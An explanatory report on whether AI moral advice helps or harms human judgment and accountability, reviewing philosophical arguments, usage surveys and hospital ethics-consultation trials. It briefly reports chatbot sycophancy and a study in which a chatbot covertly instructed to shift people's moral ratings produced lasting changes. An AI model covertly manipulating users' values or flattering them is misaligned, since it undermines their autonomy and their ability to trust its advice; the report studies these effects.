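# Does AI Ethical Advice Improve or Erode Human Moral Judgment and Accountability?

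## What AI ethical advice is and what it could change

An AI ethics adviser is an AI system that comments on what someone ought to do and leaves the decision to that person. Academic papers often call such a system an "artificial moral advisor". Some are built specifically for hospitals, but most of the advice now comes from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The operator is the person who receives the advice, makes the decision and is formally accountable for it. Operators include doctors, benefits caseworkers, managers and people seeking advice about a family quarrel. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and clinicians have asked whether the advice benefits operators, but they have often meant different things by the question.

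### Four things advice can change

Suppose a doctor in an intensive care unit has a 74-year-old patient who has spent nineteen days on a ventilator with pneumonia. His kidneys have failed. He cannot speak for himself and left no written instructions. His daughter wants treatment to continue, and his son says he would have hated this. The doctor is unsure. She describes the case to an AI system, which recommends ending life support on the grounds that recovery is very unlikely and the son can report things his father said about machines. She sleeps on it, talks to the family again, decides to stop treatment and signs the order. The patient dies the next day.

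The advice may have made the decision better or worse. Without it, the doctor might have carried on to avoid choosing between the children, and the patient would have had two more bad weeks. Or the daughter may have known something that the doctor never typed in, and stopping was a mistake.

The advice may also have changed the doctor's own moral understanding. If it made her notice the difference between what a family wants and what the patient wanted, she can use that distinction in the next case without help. If she went along because the system usually sounds sensible, that is moral deference (adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it), and she will be no better at judging the next case herself. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, say that being convinced by a model's reasons can support a user's moral growth, while deferring to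 the model can prevent or reverse it.

The system's advice may also make it less clear who is responsible for the death. The doctor signed, and consulting the system that evening does not change the doctor's formal responsibility. But if the daughter complains, the doctor may feel that the recommendation was partly responsible, and a review panel may partly agree. The company behind the system never met the patient. The term "responsibility gap" describes cases in which a machine has shaped a harmful decision and no person seems fairly answerable for it.

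The last effect is homogenization, a fall in the variety of judgments, which a doctor can't see from a single case. Suppose four hundred other doctors put similar cases to the same system that month. Without it, they would have reached different decisions, partly from carelessness and partly because they weigh a slim chance of survival differently. With one shared adviser, their decisions may differ less.

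Advice can easily improve one of these and damage another. A doctor who follows excellent recommendations without reading the reasons makes better decisions but learns little. A system that only asks questions might teach her a good deal and still leave her with the wrong answer. Narrowing the spread of judgments removes careless outliers, but it can also remove a minority view that is correct. A trial that finds better decisions therefore doesn't show how advice affects the other three.

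In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) partly accept the objection that losing understanding may not matter if the decisions are good. They argue that someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power over their own life. They make an exception for skills that a person needs in order to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them and act on it. Moral judgment looks like a clear case of this exception, which is why moral deskilling (losing the ability to judge moral questions unaided, through lack of practice) worries people more than forgetting how to read a map.

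### Forms of adviser

The doctor in the example received verdict advice, which recommends a particular option, with or without reasons. The advice was based on her own description of the case, so anything she left out was missing from the answer too. Questioning advice, often called Socratic, starts from the same kind of description but offers questions or considerations instead of a recommendation. In this case, it might include "Has anyone asked the family doctor what the patient used to say?" or "What does the daughter think her father would be living for?" Benjamin Krohmal, who directs a hospital ethics center in Washington, favours a similar approach in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024). He thinks AI tools can help clinicians spot ethical issues and can suggest questions to ask, but that a question about a specific patient should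 generally prompt a call to an ethicist.

One chatbot can give both kinds of advice, sometimes in the same conversation. The bioethicist Craig Klugman, whom Kusterbeck also interviewed, tried invented cases on Google's Gemini. Gemini handled the simple ones, but as he added detail its answers became less certain, until it offered only general steps such as arranging a family meeting. It recommended a human ethics consultation in every case. The experiment was informal and is two years old, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it does show that the form of a chatbot's advice can change with the case.

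Other systems apply fixed principles. Meier, Hein, Diepold and Buyx published one for hospital use in 2022, built on the four principles that dominate medical ethics teaching: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. According to Klugman, it could handle only fairly simple cases. It gave an answer and showed which principles it had applied, but could not explain how it got from the principles to the answer. An operator does know in advance which principles such a system applies, and can object to them. Chatbots have leanings too, but no single user would notice them, because they show up only across a great many answers. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) put 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit to several leading models and found that they consistently ranked exploration and personal growth above benevolence and connection with others.

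A preference predictor has the narrower task of using facts about a patient who cannot speak to predict what that patient would choose. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* surveyed German internists and anesthesiologists about such tools, choosing those specialties because their patients are more likely to lack the capacity to decide. The designers of these tools have already answered the main moral question by assuming that the patient's own wishes should count, so the tool only has to make a factual guess. In the example, it might estimate a 70% chance that the man would refuse further treatment, and the doctor would still have to decide whether 70% is enough to stop a ventilator.

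With all of these, a person decides whether to act on the AI's output. Delegation removes that person, so the machine itself cancels the dialysis order, sends the email or turns down the claim. The line between advice and delegation is less clear in practice, and Sharma and colleagues have the best evidence on how people gradually cross it. They separate handing over moral judgment from handing over action, and grade each from none to severe. For moral judgment, "none" means that the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. At the mild level, the user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but keeps authority, which is roughly the intensive care doctor's position. At the moderate level, the user treats the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person"), and at the severe level, the user hands over moral judgment systematically.

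In a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases of each kind occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Rates were much higher when people talked about their lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle reached at least the moderate level on at least one measure, though the measures include distorted beliefs about the facts as well as delegated judgment. An AI model graded the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study describes some users who asked for romantic messages word for word, sent them mostly unchanged and came back for the next instruction. These users formally made every decision, but it is hard to call what they received advice.

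### Who asks

About half of US adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Fewer ask them for personal advice. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April 2026 poll of 1,082 adult US citizens, 25% had used AI for advice on a personal matter, another 19% would consider it, and half would not. Rates are much higher among people who sign up for AI research. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week. But 43% of the participants used chatbots for some purpose several times a day, so they are a poor guide to the general public.

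Counts of chatbot conversations give smaller figures, because most chatbot use is for work or homework. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and classed about 6% as requests for personal guidance. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these requests, and the rest were split among ethics, parenting, law, personal development and spirituality. These figures probably understate the moral content, because each conversation was classed only under its most prominent topic. A nurse's question about whether to report a colleague could easily be counted under careers.

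*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) comes closer to counting moral conflicts. Of 10,000 opening messages to ChatGPT, 92 asked for advice, and 23 of those involved conflicting values, or about one in every 430 messages. The true figure is higher, because the count leaves out conflicts that arise later in a conversation or during an ordinary task. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026. If one in a hundred asked a moral question in a given week, that would be nine million people.

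Some users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) described using AI to step back from their first emotional reaction and think a dilemma through. Others in the same discussions objected to AI having any part in shaping moral or religious beliefs.

Americans who are more religious tend to seek moral advice from AI chatbots more often, even though they have clergy and scripture to consult and the Vatican has warned against relying on AI oracles. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered surveys of 695 Americans, conducted in March and September 2025. Participants reported how often they prayed and attended services, and how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from never to once a day or more. The correlations between religious practice and seeking advice were 0.31 and 0.33, and the link held after adjustment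 for age, education, income, social status and politics. A correlation of that size accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people, so many devout people never ask a chatbot for moral advice.

A general habit of seeking moral advice accounted for most of the link between religion and asking AI for it. Religious participants consulted more people and more sources, including chatbots. Seeing AI as a moral authority accounted for a smaller part of the link. Zheng and colleagues conclude that believers ask AI alongside their other advisers rather than instead of them. That seems plausible, but the questions about AI and other advisers used the same seven-point scale, so people who tend to choose high numbers would produce some of the same pattern. Each survey also collected data at only one point in time, so the results cannot show that religion causes people to seek advice.

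More people seem to trust AI for spiritual guidance than use it for that. One in three US adults told Barna, a firm that researches religion in America, that AI's spiritual guidance is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Yet in Barna's *Practicing Christians are Adopting AI Rapidly*, questions about faith rank near the bottom of what practicing Christians use AI for.

There is less data on clinicians. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, but that covers every kind of use. The evidence that doctors ask AI about ethics comes mostly from ethicists who worry about it. Klugman worries that clinicians will go to a chatbot to avoid a clinical ethics consultation, in which a hospital ethicist or committee advises on a disputed case, because they often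 dislike the answer they get there. He adds that an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has entered a note in the patient's chart. The note also matters for accountability because a later reviewer can read it, whereas a private question to a chatbot may leave nothing in the record.

### What would count as a better decision

Two experienced intensive care doctors could know everything about a patient on a ventilator and still disagree about whether to stop ventilation. If a panel of doctors split 60 to 40 on the question, an AI system that sided with the minority would not be wrong in the way that a system recommending ten times the right dose of a drug would be. Anthropic has sorted about 38,000 guidance conversations and still lists what good AI guidance means, and how to measure it, among its open questions.

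One response is to stop looking for a single right answer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, had models judge each one several times, and compared the spread of their judgments with that of human judgments. This is a sensible way to test whether models understate human disagreement. It is less useful to an operator, who has to choose one action and can't assume that the most common human judgment is right.

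Most researchers therefore measure a substitute, and hospital trials of ethics consultation face the same choice. The most common substitute is agreement with experts. Klugman says that the four-principles system agreed with human ethicists most of the time, and asks about the 25% of cases in which it did not. The system may have been wrong in some of those cases and the ethicists in others. A second group of ethicists might also have disagreed with the first in some cases, and without knowing how often that happens, it is difficult to say whether 25% is a lot.

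Assessing process quality avoids the problem by examining how someone reached the decision, such as whether the doctor heard from everyone with a stake and checked what the patient had said. Krohmal observes that talking to patients, their representatives and the clinical team very often resolves a disagreement that had looked entrenched, or reveals a fact that changes the answer. People who disagree about the ventilator can agree that somebody should have talked with the daughter. But someone can fill in a checklist without thinking, and even a careful process can end in a bad decision.

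Researchers can also wait and ask whether the operator still stands by the decision. Waiting matters because immediate approval can miss later regret. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent AI-drafted messages and later regretted it ("it wasn't me"), yet in feedback data, conversations with more potential for this sort of harm got more thumbs-up than average. Even a later endorsement can mislead, because advice can change the standards by which people judge their past decisions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed wrongdoing with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their moral ratings. The ratings shifted, and among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, they had not moved back. The participants had found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. Someone influenced in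 this way would sincerely endorse the advice, because it had changed the standard they used to judge it.

That leaves errors that everyone recognises, such as inventing a legal rule, overlooking a valid written refusal, or confusing who has the authority to decide. Counting these errors requires no theory of ethics, which makes it the most reliable measure available. But it also applies to the fewest cases, and the doctor's case contains no such error, whichever way she decides.

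## Arguments for and against taking moral advice from a machine

Philosophers have argued more about how taking a machine's moral advice affects a person than about whether the advice is correct, because few moral decisions contain an error that everyone recognises. Many of them wrote about hypothetical machines before ChatGPT was released, and some of their assumptions fit current chatbots poorly.

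### Acting on your own values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) argues that people will live up to their own values more often if they tell software what they value and then take its advice. It starts from the premise that people often fail to act on values they sincerely hold because they lack information, bias distorts their judgment or their willpower fails. Software can gather more information than a person can, and can apply the same criteria every time. In the paper's opening example, the moral question is easy but the facts are hard to get. Someone wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin, so they guess, and often get it wrong by their own standards.

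It is hard to deny that people fall short in this way. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, even though they do far more harm.

Giubilini and Savulescu model their artificial adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". Firth analysed moral claims in terms of how this observer would react. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind, has no personal stake, feels no passion and judges consistently. Firth's observer gives everyone the same answer, whereas the artificial adviser's advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, you should do this". Users could state their principles, answer questions from which the software would work them out, or choose a ready-made set, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. Savulescu and Hannah Maslen had proposed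 a similar adviser in 2015, in which users ranked values from a list.

An adviser like this would help a cruel user as much as a kind one. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that a panel of experts add moral filters to stop it from ever recommending, for example, killing or stealing. They accept that these filters would make its advice unreliable in the rare cases where stealing is justified, such as to save someone from starvation.

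Conflicts between values are a bigger problem. The intensive care doctor wants to respect her patient's wishes, but she also doesn't want to give up on him too early. More facts would help, but at some point she has to decide how much a slim chance of survival is worth, and a list of her values doesn't contain the answer. If she had ranked her values in advance, the software could produce an answer, but only by applying a ranking she made before she knew anything about this patient.

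Giubilini and Savulescu think that advice can help people revise their values, especially when the advice feels wrong to them. They imagine a user who wants to do the most good overall, and whose adviser recommends giving half of their income to charity. The user might decide to give a third instead, or might conclude that this moral theory asks too much, and would learn something in either case. But users learn this way only if they question the advice, and Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubts that many will. People rarely change their moral values, and they have even less reason to when a supposedly reliable computer has applied those values for them. He points out that Savulescu and Maslen themselves thought their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

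In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Savulescu and others accept that earlier proposals, including their own, overlooked how often people's values change and how often people can't state them. They now suggest a language model that learns from a person's past decisions and prompts the person to reflect on them. Richter, in *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026), objects that this adviser too would mainly affirm what its user already prefers. He thinks people develop critical judgment by meeting resistance, such as disagreement from a good friend or teacher. Chatbots already have a reputation for sycophancy (approving of whatever the user says or did), so the worry also applies to existing products.

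### Questions instead of answers

Lara's alternative, which he first developed with Jan Deckers in 2020, is an AI adviser that tests the user's reasoning but never says which option is right. He argues that advice makes people morally better only if it strengthens their ability to decide autonomously, which means reflecting on the values behind a decision, accepting them as their own and having the resolve to act on them. He thinks being told what is right doesn't strengthen this ability, because the user can accept the answer without understanding the reasons for it, whereas answering questions requires the user to reason.

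The user of Lara's proposed assistant, SocrAI, suggests an answer, and the machine checks whether the facts support it, whether its key words have a clear meaning and whether any statements contradict each other. SocrAI can also describe what the main ethical theories say about the issue, warn a user who is too tired or hungry to think well, and suggest how to carry out the user's decision. If the doctor said that stopping treatment respected her patient's wishes, SocrAI might ask how she knew, and whether a remark made years ago about machines counts as a wish about this illness. One of Lara's reservations in 2021 was that conversation with a machine was slow and clumsy, an obstacle that chatbots have since removed.

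Lara wants the assistant to be neutral between moral views, but somebody has to choose which assumptions it questions. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) gives the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", a question that implicitly recommends the pizza. An opposite objection is that an adviser with no moral content would just train people to argue well for anything. Lara replies that many popular moral views would fail a test of consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts. That is probably true, though a consistent and well-informed egoist might pass.

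Another objection is that answering an assistant's Socratic questions takes effort. In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro ends Socrates' questioning by saying he is in a hurry. Lara admits that his assistant may appeal only to people who already believe in examining their lives. A doctor who must decide by morning may have even less patience for such questions.

Lara's conclusion also seems too strong. A recommendation that comes with reasons can make people think too, if they argue with it. He also judges advice by its effect on the person who receives it, but the patient on the ventilator has more at stake in the decision than in the doctor's moral development. Lara raises a version of this point when discussing drugs that might make people more altruistic, saying that the benefits to others might compensate for the lost autonomy. He sets the question aside, but anyone choosing an adviser for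 a hospital would have to answer it.

### Being right without knowing why

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. Few people mind depending on a phone to find a restaurant, but depending on it to find out whether to eat meat seems different, even if the app is always right.

The puzzle also arises between people. Believing that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so seems odd, while trusting her about train times does not. Philosophers have called this kind of moral deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy", according to *A plea for moral deference*. Hills (2013) reviews several explanations in *Moral Testimony*, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on, or that one person cannot pass it to another by telling.

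According to the explanation most associated with Hills, deference can give someone a true moral belief but not moral understanding, which requires grasping the reasons that make the belief true. People who defer therefore lack something important even when they are right, because they need this understanding to judge new cases, to justify themselves to others and to do the right thing for the right reasons. For example, someone who knows that stealing from a friend is wrong, but not why, won't know whether it is wrong to borrow the friend's car without asking.

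Howell is more concerned with character. Virtues take practice, as a foreign language does, and a person who defers can behave well without practicing. Someone who gives up meat only because a philosopher friend said to may still feel nothing about how animals live. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also describe Iskra Fileva's argument that deference is unfair to others. A community corrects its moral mistakes when many people think about them, and those who only defer leave the thinking to everyone else.

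One reply to the objection is that much moral advice is really factual. Telling a shopper which eggs come from free-range hens is no more suspicious than giving train times, so the objection barely applies to the cup and supermarket examples that Giubilini and Savulescu use. It applies fully when the advice is about which of two values matters more.

Another reply is that deference can fall short of the ideal without being bad. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post responding to Hills, accepts that understanding is better than mere knowledge but denies that people would gain understanding by ignoring reliable advice. A doctor who disregards a sound recommendation doesn't understand the case any better as a result, and she may also get the answer wrong. This reply works well for a single decision that she would otherwise have guessed at, but less well if she would have thought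 the case through alone, because then by deferring she loses a chance to understand it.

People also take moral advice from friends, books and sermons. Landes and colleagues ask what the point of these would be if all moral advice were suspect. This is a good defence of taking advice but not of deferring to it, since most people would find it strange to believe a sermon only because a priest gave it.

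Landes and colleagues put more weight on people's ability to judge a reason for themselves, whatever its source. Suppose a friend who knows nothing about your taste in bicycles tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike, and reminds you that you only want it for five flat miles to work. You can see the point without trusting the friend. Landes and colleagues think the same applies to a language model, even one with no concern for truth. This is the best reply for users who read and weigh the reasons. But the doctor can't easily check a survival rate that the model cites, and a model can mislead her by giving good reasons for only one side.

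Some philosophers defend deferring to others on moral questions. *Moral Testimony* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of a man who trusts Sally's judgment about whether some behaviour is sexist because she has experienced far more sexism than he has. David Enoch has argued that refusing to defer to a better judge can be reckless, since other people bear the risk of a mistake. On this view, a doctor who rejects better advice in order to exercise her own judgment exposes her patient to unnecessary risk.

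This argument requires a reliable adviser and a user with good reason to believe it is reliable. The philosopher Lazar, who until about 2022 thought the field of machine ethics was mostly a waste of time, now thinks current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person (*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*). But the median person is the wrong comparison for an intensive care doctor, who has years of experience with dying patients. She would also find it hard to check the model's record, because to tell whether its past moral advice was good, she has to use the same judgment she is thinking of setting aside.

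### Losing the skill

Deferring to a machine once may do little harm, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned about the effect of doing so hundreds of times. In a 2015 paper discussed by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, she argues that people acquire moral skill through repeated practice, by noticing what matters in a situation and working out what a principle requires there. If machines do that work, people get less practice, and their skill weakens or never develops. Vallor also holds that moral skill is valuable in itself, and writes that people who could not act justly without a machine's help would be "diminished as creatures".

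The weakest step is the claim that advice takes practice away. The doctor has to describe the case before she can ask about it, and deciding which details matter is part of the skill. Without the chatbot, other users might not have thought about their problem at all. Machines can also teach. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite research in which professional Go players improved after seeing how AI programs play.

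The comparison with Go is generous, however, because players find out whether they won, and they study knowing they will have to play without the program. Someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel may never learn whether the advice was good, and can ask again next time. Even Jon Rueda, who favours the Socratic assistant, warned in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that people might come to depend on such systems and lose moral abilities.

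### Explaining the advice, and refusing it

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe a real 17-year-old patient who had been HIV positive since birth. During a hospital stay for something minor, he began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. Both his refusal and the thought of forcing him distressed the nurses. The hospital's ethicist told them that forcing a single life-saving dose on a patient can be right, but that this patient would need the drugs twice a day indefinitely, so treatment could help him in the long run only if he cooperated.

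Byrnes and Robinson argue that clinicians must be able to explain a moral decision to the patient, the family and colleagues, and that the explanation has to show why some considerations outweigh others. An AI program can report at most that it gave autonomy more weight than health, which they compare to explaining a football result by saying that one team scored more points. They conclude that clinicians who rely on the program can't properly explain their decisions.

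Byrnes and Robinson have in mind a program that learns from cases ethicists have marked as acceptable or problematic. A chatbot could easily produce the ethicist's explanation about twice-daily doses. They consider using a chatbot to explain the program's verdicts, but argue that its explanations would be rationalizations, like those of an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean so that he can play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons. This objection applies only in part to a chatbot that explains its own recommendation, but the reasons it states may still differ from whatever produced the answer.

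How much that matters depends on what people do with the explanation. The obstetrician's patient has to trust him about the medical facts, so his real motive matters a lot. The nurses can judge for themselves whether forcing drugs on a teenager twice a day for years would work, and if they find the reason convincing, they can give it to the family as their own. Human advisers are not always transparent either. Giubilini and Savulescu cite psychological research suggesting that the principles people give for their moral judgments are often rationalizations of a gut reaction.

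Byrnes and Robinson's other objection is a dilemma about authority. If staff may ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree with it, so there is no point in asking. If they must follow it, nothing stops a wrong recommendation, even one that results from a typing error. The hospital could employ ethicists to check every answer, but then it wouldn't need the program.

The claim that optional advice is pointless seems wrong. The nurses asked because they were torn, so they had no settled view for the advice to match. Hospitals already treat a human ethicist's recommendations as optional. Byrnes and Robinson answer that an ethicist gives reasons, which staff then feel pressure to address, and learns about the case through conversation. The program, they say, knows only what staff enter. Chatbots now give reasons and ask follow-up questions, so that difference has shrunk,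 but an ethicist can still walk into the room and talk to the boy.

The more serious danger is that advice may become binding even without a formal rule. Staff who are officially free to refuse a recommendation may still treat it as an order, which also affects how much blame they deserve if it is wrong.

### Advisers that inspire

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai propose a way to keep the benefits of advice without the deference. They want designers to build what they call inspiration machines, which help users see for themselves, rather than authority machines, which users have to trust. An inspiration machine works like someone who points at the window instead of telling you that it is raining.

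An inspiration machine doesn't have to be right to be useful. In one thought experiment, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. She knows the joke isn't serious, but one day it makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer Socratic advisers, but they think the user's attitude matters more than whether the machine asks questions. Even a flat statement such as "eating steak is right because it will give you the most pleasure" can inspire a user who treats it as something to think about and perhaps reject. Users will ignore a machine that doesn't seem worth listening to, but they will simply obey one that seems too authoritative. Landes and colleagues admit that this runs against people's expectation that AI assistants will make life easier.

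The main difficulty with the proposal is that designers control what the machine writes but have much less control over how people read it. A tired reader can treat a careful list of considerations as a verdict by looking only for the side with more bullet points.

### What each argument predicts

All of these arguments depend partly on testable claims about how people behave. If Giubilini and Savulescu are right, people who write down their values and later decide with an adviser's help should make choices closer to those values than people who decide alone. The gain should be largest when people lack facts and smallest when values conflict.

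If Lara's argument is right, people who have practised with an adviser that asks questions should later handle a new case better on their own than people who have received verdicts. The proposal would still fail in practice if most people gave up on the adviser after ten minutes, even if it worked for the rest.

If users judge reasons for themselves, advice with good reasons should persuade them more than a bare recommendation does. If the bare recommendation is just as persuasive, they are probably deferring. Landes and colleagues tested this by comparing advice that gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. Hills's argument suggests also asking people who changed their minds to explain why, and then to judge a related case. Supporting Enoch's defence of deference would instead require evidence that the adviser makes fewer serious mistakes than the particular operators who consult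 it.

Vallor's prediction takes the longest to test, because no single laboratory session could show the effect. If it is right, people who often ask AI for moral advice will get worse over months or years at judging cases without help, compared with similar people who rarely ask.

Byrnes and Robinson's dilemma yields two predictions. Clinicians who are free to ignore an AI recommendation should decide much as they would have without it, and clinicians whose hospital expects them to comply should act on errors that researchers deliberately put in the advice. Testing Byrnes and Robinson's transparency objection would require a different experiment, in which some clinicians consult an ethicist, others consult an AI system, and all explain their decisions to reviewers who don't know which they used. If the objection is right, the reviewers should find the explanations from clinicians who consulted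 an ethicist clearly better.

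## Trials of ethics consultation in hospitals

Hospital ethicists already give the kind of advice that people are now getting from AI. *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2016) traces their work to the mid-1970s, and researchers were evaluating it by the late 1980s. *An Ethics Consultation Service in a Teaching Hospital* (1988) reports that the doctors who requested consultations called them "very important" in 36 of 51 cases.

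Ethics consultation has the longest research record of any form of professional ethical advice, probably because hospitals made it routine. In 1995, the body that accredits US hospitals recommended that they have some way to resolve ethical dilemmas, according to *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) report in *Clinical ethics consultations* that the number of consultations in US hospitals has risen by 94% since 2000.

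Clinicians are free to ignore an ethicist's advice, and four randomised trials have tested whether consultation changes what happens to patients anyway.

### How a consultation runs

Suppose the doctor with the 74-year-old patient on a ventilator had called the hospital's ethicist instead of describing the case to an AI system. In many hospitals, a nurse could have made the call. The ethicist would read the chart, visit the patient, and talk to the doctors, the nurses, the daughter and the son. *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation* advises consultants to gather and analyse all the relevant information before making a recommendation. In the largest trial, that information covered at least the medical facts, the patient's quality of life, the patient's known or likely values, and any other important circumstances, according to AHRQ, the US government agency that funded the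 trial.

Then the ethicist usually brings people together. At Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan, staff must consult the ethics team before they withdraw life support from any patient. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes meetings at which the team explains the law to the family and clinicians and asks relatives what the patient would have chosen. In the ventilator case, the daughter might first hear at such a meeting what her father had said about machines.

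The ethicist writes a note in the chart with a recommendation or a range of acceptable options, so a consultation often combines verdict advice with questioning advice. The treating doctor then decides with the patient or family. The American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultations* (2022) gives the consultant an advisory role, and intensive care staff seem to prefer that role. *The need for clinical ethics consultation* (Filippini, Nicoli and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 73 intensive care staff in Brescia, Italy, before their unit had an ethics service. About 70% wanted a "facilitator" who would help colleagues find a shared solution, while 16 people wanted someone to offer solutions.

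### Trials in disputed cases

Lawrence Schneiderman, a doctor at the University of California, San Diego, led the first two trials. A pilot published in 2000 enrolled 70 patients in the intensive care units (ICUs) of one university medical centre. The main trial, published in 2003, enrolled 551 adults in seven US hospitals. In both, nurses looked for patients whose treatment involved a conflict of values. Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* lists the conflicts that qualified in 2003, such as disagreement within the team over whether to keep treating aggressively, or among relatives over who should speak for the patient.

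Among patients who died in the 2003 trial, those in the consultation group spent an average of 8.7 days in hospital, compared with 11.6 days under usual care. They also spent 6.5 days on a ventilator instead of 8.2. The difference in days of artificial feeding and fluids could have been due to chance. *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients* found no difference in survivors' treatment between the groups. The pilot found a much larger reduction of 7.7 ventilator days among patients who died, but there were only 42 of them.

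In the 2003 trial, 211 of the 278 patients assigned to ethics consultation had one, but so did 77 of the 273 assigned to usual care, because staff could still ask for it. If consultation shortens treatment, this overlap would make the measured reduction smaller than the real one. But the reduction is also less certain than the published results suggest. When the Cochrane reviewers recalculated the margins of error, the ranges for ICU days and ventilator days included the possibility of no reduction.

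Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, describe a smaller trial in three surgical ICUs in Taipei. They enrolled 62 patients for whom a doctor or nurse had requested a consultation, and assigned 33 to have one. Staff reported a consensus on the goal of care for 28 of these 33 patients, compared with 7 of the 29 in the usual-care group.

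That difference is very large, but Chen and colleagues defined consensus differently for each group. Under usual care, the family and the clinical team had to agree on an option. In the consultation group, following any option the ethicist had called acceptable counted as consensus. If the ethicist had accepted both stopping and continuing treatment, almost any decision would have counted, including one the daughter still opposed.

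Patients in the consultation group also left hospital or died sooner. Their median stay after the dispute arose was 7 days, compared with 21 days under usual care. Their median total stay was 25 days, compared with 70. Medians don't subtract exactly, but most of that 45-day difference seems to come from time in hospital before anyone asked for a consultation, so the groups were probably unequal from the start. With only 62 patients, that can easily happen by chance.

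### A trial that did not wait for a dispute

Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and colleagues (2013) tested a more ambitious service in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*. An ethicist became involved with patients who had spent five days in the ICU of a San Francisco hospital, whether or not anyone disagreed about their treatment. The aim was to find conflicts and deal with them before they grew. The ethicist asked about the patient's and family's values, made recommendations if there was a problem, and followed the patient until discharge.

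In one trial, researchers assigned 174 patients to an ethics consultation service and 210 to usual care, and nothing clearly improved. Patients who died had spent 23 days in hospital with the service and 21 without it, and 14.6 days on a ventilator compared with 13.7. Their treatment cost about $167,000 with the service and $165,000 without it. Among patients and relatives, 75% of those in the service group gave the care one of the top two ratings, compared with 84% under usual care. Staff rated care slightly higher with the service. Both differences in ratings could be due to chance.

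| Trial | Patients | Deaths: consultation / usual care | ICU days compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman pilot, 2000 | 70, in dispute | 60% / 60% | 9 fewer, among those who died |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | 551, in dispute | 63% / 58% | 1.4 fewer, among those who died |
| Andereck and colleagues | 384, in the ICU for five days | 32% / 25% | No difference, among those who died |
| Chen and colleagues | 62, consultation requested | 79% / 72% | 13 fewer, among all patients |

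The results most likely conflict because the trials enrolled different patients. In the 2003 trial, people already disagreed about the treatment or were about to, and more than half of the patients died. In the San Francisco trial, most patients left hospital alive, and the ethicist may often have had no dispute to settle. The Cochrane reviewers suggest a similar explanation.

Chance may also explain some of the difference in results. The San Francisco comparison is based on 108 deaths and the 2003 comparison on 329, so Andereck and colleagues could easily have missed a reduction of a day or two. No trial has compared the two kinds of service directly. So far, the trials give hospitals more reason to offer advice on disputed cases than on every long-stay patient. The same caution might apply to software that comments on cases without being asked.

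### Counting only the patients who died

All three American trials measured treatment given to patients who died, which Andereck and colleagues called "nonbeneficial". But a doctor deciding whether to continue treatment doesn't yet know who will die. A week on a ventilator may save one patient and only delay another's death, and the two can look the same on the first day. The Cochrane reviewers add that some of this treatment probably matched what the patients wanted. Uday Nanavaty, a critical care doctor who reviewed the 2003 trial for Relias Media, recalls the mother of a dying young woman asking why there was a hurry to withdraw care.

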